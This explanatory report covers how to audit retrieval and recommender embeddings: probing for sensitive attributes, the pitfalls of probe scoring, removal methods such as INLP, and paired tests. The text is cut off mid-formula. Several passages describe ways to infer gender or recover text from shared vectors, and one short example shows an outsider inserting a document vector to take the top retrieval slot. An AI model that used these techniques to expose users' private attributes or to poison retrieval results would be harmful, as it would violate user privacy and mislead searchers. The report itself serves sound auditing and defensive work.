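# Auditing what search and recommendation embeddings encode about users and content

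## How embeddings decide what people see, and what an audit asks of them

An embedding is a list of numbers, also called a vector, that represents a text, an item or a person. Search engines, recommender systems and chatbots that look things up use embeddings to pick a handful of candidates out of millions. The system compares the vector for a query or a person with the vectors for the candidates and keeps the closest ones. A vector usually has hundreds of entries, none of them labelled. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) explain in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* that this makes it hard to find out why someone got a particular recommendation, or what the vector contains about them. An audit of embeddings is a set of tests for finding this out.

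### From a text to a ranked list

The model that produces an embedding is called an encoder. For text, it is usually a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The encoder splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token based on that token and the ones around it. It then pools these vectors into one for the whole text, by either averaging them or taking the vector at one fixed position.

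A dense retriever is a search component that ranks documents by their embeddings. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) built an influential early one in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, with one encoder for questions and another for passages, each of which outputs 768 numbers. They cut English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and stored a precomputed vector for each in an index, so only the question has to be encoded at search time. A network that took the question and a passage together could compare them in more detail, but it would have to process every document again for each new query. *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (2021) points out that this does not scale to large collections. A dense retriever therefore has a database, important for the rest of this report, that holds a vector for every document, computed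 before any query arrives.

Embeddings are attractive because they can match texts that don't share words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage that calls Sauron a "villain". BM25, the standard word-matching method, has trouble connecting the two, but a dense retriever can place them close together. On questions that people had typed into Google, the dense retriever put a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results 78.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%, where annotators wrote the questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words.

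The simplest way to compare two vectors is the dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count:

$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

Suppose a query has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and two documents, A and B, have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product. The cosine with the query is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80 for A and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for B, so B ranks first. The system keeps only the top k documents, and its builders set k. If k is 1, the person who asked doesn't see A.

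Doubling the length of A, to (2, 0), leaves its cosine with the query at 0.80 but raises its dot product to 1.60, so a system that ranks by dot product would put it first. An auditor therefore has to use the same measure as the live system. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a worse problem in one common way of training a recommender. Training fixes the dot products, but an arbitrary rescaling can still change the cosines. In the full-size version of the model, one permissible rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the ambiguity disappears if training holds the vectors to length 1. Steck and colleagues likewise recommend training for cosine if one means to use it.

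Some text retrievers also keep one vector per token. They match each token of the query with the most similar token of the document and add up the scores. *UIBK-Embedding* (Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt, 2026) combines this token matching with a whole-text vector in a single index. In such a system, a test of the whole-text vector covers only part of the score.

### Where the results go

A search engine shows its top k documents to a person, but in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) they go to a language model, which writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. Its system retrieved a few passages per question (five or ten during training) and joined each one to the question. The language model computed the probability of each answer given each passage, and the system averaged these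 probabilities, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores. A passage's embedding therefore influenced both whether the language model received the passage and how much the passage affected the answer's probability.

A person who reads only the finished answer can't see which documents ranked too low to be retrieved. But the language model can partly make up for bad retrieval. On one benchmark, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, using what the language model had learned in training. A skew in the retrieved documents may therefore be weaker in the answer, so an auditor of a RAG system has to measure it in both.

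### Vectors for people and items

A recommender matches items to a person instead of a query. It needs a user embedding for each person and an item embedding for each thing it can recommend, and there are three main ways to get them.

Matrix factorization starts from a mostly empty table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and an entry wherever a user rated, bought or watched something. Training finds a short vector $p_u$ for each user and $q_i$ for each item, so that the dot product $q_i \cdot p_u$ is close to the known entries. Dot products then fill the empty cells, and the system recommends the items with the highest values to the user. This relies on the assumption, stated in *Recommender Systems* (2023), that users with similar tastes have similar vectors. In the version that Steck and colleagues analyse, a user's vector is the sum of the vectors for the items they have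 consumed. If those items hint at an illness, the sum can encode that hint even though nobody entered a diagnosis.

The second way is to run an encoder over a person's sequence of actions. *PALATE* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder that the delivery company DoorDash uses to rank ads. A transformer takes up to 200 of a consumer's clicks and orders, each with the store, the hour and the day of the week, and learns to predict which businesses the consumer will turn to next. It outputs a vector of 256 numbers, which a daily job refreshes for tens of millions of consumers. Each business has a vector in the same space. The live ad ranker uses the user vector, the business vector, their entry-by-entry product and their cosine, along with older hand-built signals, rather than sorting by dot product alone, so nobody could work out the final ranking from just the embeddings.

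Leaving an attribute out of a model's input may not keep it out of the vectors the model learns. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the business's category from the inputs, the share of correct businesses that the model recovered in its top ten fell only from 46.91% to 46.28%. Their explanation is that the vectors learned for individual businesses probably encode the category already. A restaurant category is harmless, but the same thing could happen with gender or religion.

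The third way is to apply a text encoder to descriptions. *RecoAtlas* (2026), a test environment for shopping agents, encodes the titles and descriptions of Amazon products with an off-the-shelf model and scales each vector to length 1. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which one language model encodes text about members and the text of posts into a shared space. The system then picks posts by cosine similarity. At Netflix, Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026) mix the approaches in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, building the vector for a title from viewing data, language embeddings, human annotations and a graph of facts about titles. A newly launched title has no viewing data, so its score depends on the other three. A text encoder's errors about descriptions can therefore end up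 in a recommender.

### Training on pairs, and why no coordinate has a name

The encoder learns its numbers from examples of things that belong together, such as a question $q$ and a passage $p^+$ that answers it. Karpukhin and colleagues minimised this loss, where the $p_j^-$ are passages that do not answer the question:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

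The loss falls when the right passage scores higher and the wrong ones lower. Most of the wrong passages are answers to other questions in the same batch, so they don't have to be collected separately. For each question, the training also included one passage that shared many of its words but didn't contain the answer. Current encoders use the same idea on a much larger scale. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes three rounds of this training, first on broad data, then on retrieval with deliberately difficult wrong answers, and then on a mixture of tasks. Abdallah and colleagues began with 331 million pairs of texts.

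Two vectors therefore end up close when the training data paired things like them. Such things often have similar meanings, but not always. If the pairs come from clicks, closeness reflects what people clicked on, including any habits or prejudices behind those clicks.

The loss contains only similarities between vectors, so nobody chooses what a coordinate means. Rotating the whole space in the earlier example by a quarter turn moves the query to (−0.6, 0.8), A to (0, 1) and B to (−0.8, 0.6). Every vector has new coordinates, but the scores are still 0.80 and 0.96. Steck and colleagues note the same freedom in matrix factorization, where any rotation of a solution is an equally good solution. If an embedding encodes politics or gender, the attribute is therefore more likely to lie along a direction that combines many entries than in a single entry. Auditors look for such directions with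 probes, which are small classifiers that predict an attribute from a vector. They also use sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions that people can then try to name.

Unlike a rotation, retraining can change the results as well as the embeddings. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) trained ten copies of the same matrix factorization model on the same data, changing only the random starting values. They measured the overlap between top-ten lists as the number of items on both lists divided by the number on either. On three of their five datasets, the overlap was 0.50 or lower for all three methods they tried, and in the worst case it was 0.05. Audit findings about such a model therefore describe one trained version of it.

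### Scoring a ranked list

To say whether results got worse, an auditor needs a number for the quality of a ranking. Two are common. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) suits queries with one right answer. If the right answer is at rank $r$, the query scores $1/r$, and MRR is the average over all queries. NDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, also works when several documents are relevant, or relevant to different degrees. It adds up the relevance of the top ten results, after dividing each by a discount that grows with its position:

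$$\mathrm{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\mathrm{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Dividing by the value for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. Abdallah and colleagues report 59.79 in this form on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, against 57.22 for the strongest earlier model of similar size. With a single relevant document, the two measures look like this:

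| Rank of the right answer | Reciprocal rank | NDCG@10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0 |

Both measures give the most weight to the top results, which can hide harm. Moving the right answer from first to second place in one query out of ten lowers MRR by 0.05. Moving it from 20th to 100th place in every query lowers MRR by only 0.04, even though someone who reads twenty results would now miss the answer. Neither measure detects political tilt, because both scores stay the same when a right-leaning article replaces an equally relevant left-leaning one. A test for tilt therefore has to count the articles on each side.

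### Four questions

The tests in an audit fall under four questions, and each needs a different kind of access.

- Can someone read an attribute from the vector? The tester needs vectors, and labels for the people or texts behind them.
- Does the attribute change the results? The tester needs to run queries or user histories that differ in the attribute, and see what comes back.
- Can someone recover the source text, or the identity of the person, from the vector? The tester needs the vectors and usually the encoder too.
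- Can an outsider's document capture the results? The tester needs a way to add documents to a copy of the collection.

Evidence suggests that the result of the easiest audit test can't stand in for the results of the others. *MultiContrievers* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) found that gender could be read from the document vectors of its dense retrievers, and that the same retrievers did better on queries about one gender than on queries about the other. Removing the gender information from the vectors left this gap the same size, which suggests that it came from the queries or the document collection. The removal did lower NDCG@10 by about five points on queries that depend on gender, such as one about the first female prime minister of Finland, but not on neutral ones, so the retrievers had been using the information. The study tested one retriever design, with a removal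 method that catches only linear traces, so it doesn't rule out encoded gender as a cause of such gaps in dense retrievers generally.

An attribute can also change the results even when the retriever uses no embeddings. In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) wrote left-leaning and right-leaning queries about the same news stories, and compared the same health questions in African American Language and mainstream English. Dense retrievers returned more articles that matched the query's political lean, and ranked the right medical answer lower for the African American Language versions. BM25, which uses no embeddings, showed both effects too. Tang and colleagues could identify lean and dialect from the dense retrievers' query vectors, but they call this "a prerequisite for, not proof of" an effect beyond vocabulary.

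To protect Reddit users who later delete a post, Tang and colleagues withheld the text of the posts but published the embeddings of the titles. Reading "liberal" from one of those vectors narrows it down to one of 1,327 posts but doesn't reveal its wording. Someone with the same encoder and a list of candidate titles could try to recover the wording, without inferring anything about politics, by encoding each candidate and looking for a match. This would work just as well for a title that no retriever treats unfairly. Anyone who recovers a full text also learns every attribute that the text states.

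Capturing results requires none of this. In the earlier example, B ranked first for the query at (0.8, 0.6) with a cosine of 0.96. If an outsider can add a document with the vector (0.8, 0.6), that document gets a cosine of 1.00 and takes first place, and the outsider learns nothing about the person who asked. Outsiders can't do this if only the owner can write to the collection, but the stored vectors may still reveal everything else.

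## Reading sensitive attributes from embeddings with probes

To test whether an embedding contains a sensitive attribute, auditors usually train a probe to predict the attribute from the vectors. For example, if they have the vectors of a few thousand people and know each person's gender, they can train a probe to distinguish women from men, which nobody could do by looking at the 768 numbers in a vector. The test is easy to run, but the probe's score is harder to interpret.

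### The steps of a probe

A probe learns from labelled examples. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), each example pairs a vector that a language model computes from clinical notes with the patient's race, which the health record gives as one of five categories. The tester keeps this encoder frozen, or unchanged, while training the probe, because otherwise the encoder could learn the attribute during the test. The tester fits the probe to 20,000 examples, uses another 2,500 to choose between settings, and measures accuracy on a final 2,500 that the probe has never seen. This last set shows whether the probe has found a pattern or only memorised its examples. All three sets contain equal numbers from each category, so guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the study reports how far the probe's accuracy is from that figure.

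Most probes are linear. They multiply each entry of the vector $x$ by a weight, add up the results, and turn the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Let $p$ be the probability that a user is a woman, and suppose training gives the weights $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ = 0. A user at (1, 0) has a sum of 0.6 and a probability of 0.65, so the probe predicts "woman". A user at (−1, 0.25) has a sum of −0.4 and a probability of 0.40, so it predicts "man". The weights $w$ define a direction in the space, and $p$ rises as a vector lies further along it.

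An attribute can also form a pattern that no single direction captures, for example if the women's vectors lie in two clusters on either side of the men's. So testers often add a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

Few real datasets contain equal groups. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, predicted gender from the ratings in MovieLens 1M, a public collection of a million film ratings by 6,040 people, of whom 72% are men. A program that always answers "man" is right about 72% of these people without having learned anything. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on men and the accuracy on women, is (100 + 0) / 2 = 50%, which is chance. The study's classifiers used the ratings directly rather than embeddings, but the same scoring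 problem applies to probes on embeddings.

Roy and colleagues report accuracy for each gender, so the balanced figure in the last column is easy to work out:

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | On men (%) | On women (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "man" | 71.7 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 |
| AdaBoost | 69.7 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 70.2 |
| XGBoost | 77.6 | 84.3 | 60.3 | 72.3 |
| Linear support vector machine | 80.0 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 80.3 |

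AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules, is less accurate than the constant guess, although it clearly detects gender. XGBoost, which combines decision trees, has an accuracy only 2.4 points below that of the support vector machine, a linear classifier, but its balanced accuracy is 8 points lower because it recognises only 60% of the women.

Many studies instead report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. Chance is again 0.5, whatever the group sizes.

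### Has the probe read the attribute or learned the task?

Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a high score has two possible explanations. The vector may encode the attribute in an orderly way, or the probe may have learned the task by itself from whatever the vector contains. If a vector preserves everything in a text, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn anything that follows from the text.

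The difference hardly matters for privacy, since an attacker can use as flexible a classifier as they like, but it matters to an auditor who wants to determine which of two encoders represents gender more strongly, or whether a retriever is likely to use gender when it ranks documents.

Hewitt and Liang's test is a control task, in which the probe has to learn random labels. They used ELMo, an early language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector, and 45 part-of-speech tags such as "noun". For the control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, while an MLP got 97.3% and 92.8%. The probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the MLP did nearly as well on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang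 call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks reward pure memorising and hardly resemble the real task, because they always give a word the same tag, while a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when vectors from a model with random weights replaced those of the trained model. The control score, which was meant to measure only the probe, therefore depends partly on the vectors.

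The method also needs changes before it suits an audit of users, because words recur but each user has only one vector. If every user got a random label, no probe could predict the labels of unseen users, and the control would always score at chance. A useful control has to attach its labels to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict success or failure from a language model's internal states. Such a probe could score well just by identifying a state's position and predicting the usual success rate there. The study therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for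 the other. An auditor of biographies could likewise shuffle gender labels among people with the same occupation. If a probe did as well on the shuffled labels, its accuracy would have come from occupation.

### Counting bits instead of errors

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to predict labels correctly. In its setup, Alice has vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She needs fewer bits if the vectors reveal the labels.

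Without using the vectors, she can send $n$ labels from $k$ classes in $n \log_2 k$ bits. To do better, she sends them in blocks. The first block goes at full price. Alice and Bob then train the same probe on it and use the probe's predictions to shorten the next block, where a label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits if the probe gave it probability $p$. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. Write $y_j$ for the label of vector $x_j$, $m$ for the number of labels in the first of $S$ blocks, and $p_r$ for the predictions of the probe trained on everything before block $r$. The online code length is then

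$$L_{\mathrm{online}} = m \log_2 k + \sum_{r=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j \in \text{block } r} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_r(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

and the score is

$$\mathrm{compression} = \frac{n \log_2 k}{L_{\mathrm{online}}}$$

Take 1,000 labels in two classes. At full price they cost 1,000 × log₂ 2 = 1,000 bits. With a probe that learns quickly, the costs might look like this:

| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Bits per label | Total bits |
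| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | nothing | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 labels | 0.50 | 50 |
| 201–400 | 200 labels | 0.25 | 50 |
| 401–1,000 | 400 labels | 0.10 | 60 |

The total is 260 bits, so the compression is 1,000 / 260 = 3.8. If a probe on another encoder's vectors needs 0.90 bits per label in the second block and 0.60 in the third, but the same 0.10 in the last, the total is 370 bits and the compression is 2.7. Both probes do equally well in the last block, so a test of final accuracy could miss the difference.

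Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with this score. On the vectors from ELMo's lowest layer, their MLP was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so accuracy looks useless as a measure of what the vectors contain. The code length was, as expected, greater for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits). One layer up, the random tags took more than five times as many bits as the real ones.

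Class imbalance also inflates compression. In a collection that is 85% male, a probe that ignores the vectors and uses only this percentage needs about 0.61 bits per label, which already gives a compression of 1.6. That is the baseline for judging a probe on this collection, and the baseline is 1 only when the classes are equal.

### Subtracting what the words already give away

A gender probe on biographies may succeed simply because biographies say "she" or "he". Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure what an embedding adds to such token-level features. Their baseline $B$ is the vector that a model assigns to a word before looking at its context. They train one probe on the baseline joined to the embedding $\phi(X)$, another on the baseline joined to zeros, and subtract:

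$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;0])$$

An older method probes the embedding and the baseline separately and subtracts the baseline's score from the embedding's, which can understate what the embedding adds. Suppose that 95 of 100 words allow only one tag, and that an embedding records only the tags of the other five. Probed alone, the embedding scores far below the baseline, but together they identify all 100 tags. In ELMo, the older method found 0.16 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the baseline in the upper layer and 0.20 in the layer below it. Conditional probing found 0.20 and 0.22, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the words alone already provided.

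An audit could use a count of pronouns, first names and other telling words as the baseline. If adding the embedding doesn't improve on the baseline's predictions, the leak comes from the vocabulary, and a different encoder may not help. This check is relevant to the political lean and dialect that Tang and colleagues read from query vectors, since they warned that vocabulary might explain the effects they saw.

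Hewitt and colleagues also answer an objection to probing itself. Pimentel and colleagues point out that computing a vector from a text can't add information, so the text always contains at least as much as its embedding, and measuring the embedding's information seems pointless. Hewitt and colleagues reply with the example of an encrypted document. In theory it contains as much information about its topic as the readable version, but nobody can use that information without the key. A probe measures the information a given kind of classifier can use. This is the relevant quantity when a database of vectors leaks, because the thief has no text to read.

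### When a probe finds nothing

A score near chance can mean that the attribute is absent, or that the test was too weak to find it. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe three different results from one probe on one language model. Its AUC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". The AUC is 0.70 on realistic text, where about seven sentences in ten mention no demographic attribute. It is 0.55, indistinguishable from chance, on a hundred sentences with even fewer demographic mentions.

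They derive the best AUC that a linear probe can reach when only a share $\alpha$ of the texts carries any sign of the attribute:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

Here $s$ is the distance between the two groups of marked texts, measured against the spread within each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover the cases in which both, one or neither of the two compared texts is marked. When neither is marked, the probe can only guess. Hai and Li measured values of $s$ between about 8 and 40 in six language models, which puts both $\Phi$ terms close to 1. The ceiling is then about 0.75 for $\alpha$ = 0.3 and about 0.55 for $\alpha$ = 0.05. Under their assumptions, even a nonlinear probe can't exceed this ceiling. To detect an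 attribute that shows in half as many texts, an auditor needs four times as many examples.

A probe for something like a rare illness can have a low AUC over all users and still expose some of them. If 5% of users have histories that hint at their health, a probe with an AUC of 0.55 could still reveal the health of that 5% with near certainty. An auditor should therefore also check how often the probe is right when it is most confident.

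A linear probe can also miss a signal that an MLP finds. *FairSplit* (2026) divides image embeddings into one part meant to hold a sensitive attribute and one meant to be free of it. With one widely used image encoder, a linear probe on the second part reached a balanced accuracy of only 50 to 64%, but an MLP recovered the attribute in every setting.

### Gender in 25 retrievers

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues applied description-length probing to dense retrievers. They started with 25 copies of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, that differed only in their random seeds. They trained a retriever from each, treating chunks of the same document as matches and chunks of different documents as mismatches. Then they probed the BERT models and the retrievers for gender and occupation, using web biographies of people in 28 professions (55% of them men) and a set of Wikipedia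 pages. They excluded one retriever from the analysis because it failed every search test, although its training had looked normal.

Training the retrievers on matching chunks made gender and occupation easier to extract than they were from the original BERT models, although neither attribute appeared in the training objective. Compression rose by 4 to 12 points for gender (9 to 47%, depending on the seed) and by about 2 points for occupation (19 to 38%). How easily gender could be extracted varied widely among the BERT models but little among the retrievers.

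On most BEIR datasets, the amount of gender information that probes could extract from a retriever's embeddings did not correlate significantly with its search quality, and one of the four significant correlations was negative. The team then selected "who" questions from real Google queries and hand-labeled those whose answers depend on gender, such as "Who plays the sister in Home Alone 3?". Retrievers with more extractable gender information did better on these questions, but not on gender-neutral "who" questions.

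A correlation can't show that the retrievers use gender, so the team removed it. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*. The procedure is:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Subtract from every vector its component along the classifier's direction. The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
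3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, since other directions may still carry the attribute.
4. Repeat until no linear classifier does better than always naming the largest group.

The earlier probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the user at (1, 0) has a component of 0.6 along it. Subtracting 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.64, −0.48). The weighted sum is now 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0, so the probe's probability is 0.5. For an attribute with two groups, each round removes one dimension, so a vector of 768 numbers can go through dozens of rounds and keep most of its content.

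INLP removes only what linear classifiers can find. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of it on word vectors with male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but an MLP still reached 85.0%. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes still recovered some demographic signal from chest X-ray embeddings after a different linear method had been used to remove it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, computed from averages, protects against linear classifiers about as well as INLP's repeated rounds and disturbs the remaining content less.

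Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues applied the projection to both queries and documents before taking dot products. Compression for gender fell to 1.4, which they describe as nearly none. Removing gender this way lowered NDCG@10 by 5 points on questions that depend on gender and did not lower it on neutral ones. If the projection had simply damaged the vectors, scores should have fallen on both kinds of question.

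Performance fell equally on questions about men and questions about women, so the gap between them stayed the same. If the gap comes from the queries or the documents, as the team concludes, articles about women might be less informative, for instance, or the questions about women might be harder. In earlier work on language models, by contrast, models with more extractable gender were more biased when they classified biographies, and reducing the gender information reduced the bias. A probe score alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a system treats people unequally.

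INLP removes only linear traces of an attribute, but this matters less here than it would for a neural network that processes the vectors further. For a fixed query, the dot product is a linear function of the document's vector, so a purely nonlinear trace of gender in the document can't directly affect the score. A bigger gap in the argument is that INLP hides an attribute across a whole dataset, but a classifier may still find it within a subgroup, such as nurses, as Ravfogel and colleagues note. Documents compete for the top ten mostly with others on the same topic, so gender could still separate the biographies of prime ministers after INLP has hidden it across biographies in general. The study didn't test this.

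The study also covers only one retriever design and one language, English, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that other languages encode gender in more complex ways. They mention nonlinear removal as a next step. *Shielded Representations* (2023) presents one such method, which uses the gradients of a neural classifier instead of the direction of a linear one.

The labels are also binary. The Wikipedia data included people with other genders, but only about 180 in 6 million, and the team left them out because such a small class would distort the score. A third class raises the uniform code length from 1 bit per label to 1.58, so compression would increase by more than half without any change in the vectors. An audit of small groups therefore needs a different measure or a separate probe for each group.

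### Attributes in recommenders

As with the business categories at DoorDash, a recommender can encode gender or age without ever receiving either. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, attribute this to the correlation between these attributes and what people watch or buy. In the attack they describe, the attacker obtains user embeddings, trains a probe on those of users who have disclosed the attribute, and applies it to everyone else. Attackers may well be able to obtain the embeddings, because companies often share them with outside service providers. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, note that people tend to regard embeddings as private because humans can't read them.

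A probe of user embeddings, like a probe of text, needs a baseline, and the natural one is how well the raw behaviour predicts the same attribute. In the more careful of their two experiments, which tested on every user once, Roy and colleagues predicted gender from MovieLens ratings alone with an AUC of 0.86. On a Yahoo film dataset the AUC was 0.81, although users had given only about 27 ratings each, compared with 166 on MovieLens. Vectors computed only from these ratings can't contain more information than the ratings do, but sharing the vectors can still spread that information to people who never had the ratings.

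Roy and colleagues also tested whether knowing stereotypes helps an attacker. They asked 630 people about their tastes and found, for instance, that men's odds of strongly preferring action films were 5.4 times women's, while women's odds of strongly preferring family films were 6.7 times men's. They then counted how many films each user had rated from typically male and female genres, and gave the classifier both counts. On MovieLens this raised the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.87, presumably because the ratings already contained most of the pattern.

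An attacker may not need ratings or user vectors. In *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Hayder (2026) inferred users' gender from the films recommended to them. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples such as (user, watched, film), and an embedding model learns a vector for each part. In RotatE, the model Hayder used, the relation rotates the first vector, and a triple counts as plausible if the result lands near the last vector. Hayder used one RotatE model to recommend films and a second, smaller one as the attacker. The attacker model received only the recommended films, without the users' histories. Hayder tested whether it ranked the correct gender first for the 10% of users whose gender had been hidden from it.

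| Data | Top 5 recommendations | Top 10 recommendations | 10 random films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo Movies | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| MovieLens 100K | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

These are plain accuracies, and Hayder compares them with a chance level of about 0.5. Yet 71% of the users in Roy and colleagues' version of the Yahoo data are men, so always answering "man" would score about as well as the attack. The last column shows that the attack did not always answer "man", because its score fell to about half when random films were added, and a constant answer would have left the score unchanged. On MovieLens the score fell from 0.71 with no films replaced by random ones to 0.65 with three, 0.60 with five and 0.57 with seven. Recommendation lists therefore carry a signal about gender, but we would need accuracies for each gender to know how strong it is.

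*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) extends this kind of attack to age and occupation. The attacker can train a stand-in recommender, align its item vectors with other item vectors, and classify users by the items that the real system recommends to them. Public film datasets record gender, age and occupation, which helps explain why these attributes are studied so often. They don't record health or politics, so a tester probing for those has to find labels elsewhere.

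### Labels when nobody has disclosed anything

A small group of users who state an attribute may be enough to infer it for others. Beková and Alves cite work that inferred gender from ratings after only a few users had disclosed theirs. When no users have disclosed the attribute, testers and attackers use proxies.

One proxy for people's politics is whom they follow. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) places Twitter users in a two-dimensional political space according to the politicians they follow, assuming that people mostly follow those they agree with. Users don't have to state their views, but the researchers have to work out afterwards what the directions in the space mean. Earlier work on French Twitter found that such positions agreed well with users' descriptions of themselves.

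A language model can also guess sensitive attributes. In *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025), the model generates several personas with different backgrounds and, in the role of each one, infers a user's gender from the list of films the user has watched. A final step weighs these guesses and the reasons for them to produce one answer. The method is meant to make recommendations fairer when no labels exist, but an attacker could use the same prompts.

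Proxy labels can make a probe look better than it is. If a language model labels everyone who watches romances as a woman, a probe can match those labels perfectly by detecting romances. Even a plausible proxy may reveal little about gender. In Roy and colleagues' study, the balance between typically male and typically female genres matched the gender of 74.5% of MovieLens users, which the study treats as evidence of strong stereotypes in the data. But 72% of the users are men, so labelling everyone a man would have been almost as accurate.

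Errors in the labels can also make a leak look smaller. Suppose a probe classifies 90% of the people in each group correctly, the proxy labels are correct for 80%, and their errors are independent. The two agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of people, so a tester who relied on the proxy would report 74% accuracy instead of 90%. A final test on a few hundred held-out users who stated the attribute themselves would reveal either kind of error.

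## Testing whether an attribute changes the results

Since a probe can't show whether an attribute affects what people see, auditors also compare the results, usually with a paired test. The auditor prepares two versions of a query or document that differ only in the attribute, runs both through the retriever, and compares the rankings. If nothing else differs, the attribute must have caused any difference in the rankings. It is hard to change only the attribute, so auditors spend much of their effort ruling out other explanations.

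### Swapping names, and what else changes with them

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, ran a paired test on résumé search. They ranked résumés by cosine similarity to job postings, using four commercial embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. The résumés had no names at first, so the team added first names typical of Black women, white women, Black men or white men, always with the surname Williams. They then changed the name and checked whether the résumé stayed in the top $n$. Their measure, exclusion, is the share that dropped out:

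$$\mathrm{exclusion}_n(p) = \frac{|\{d \in D_n(p) : \mathrm{rank}_p(d') > n\}|}{|D_n(p)|}$$

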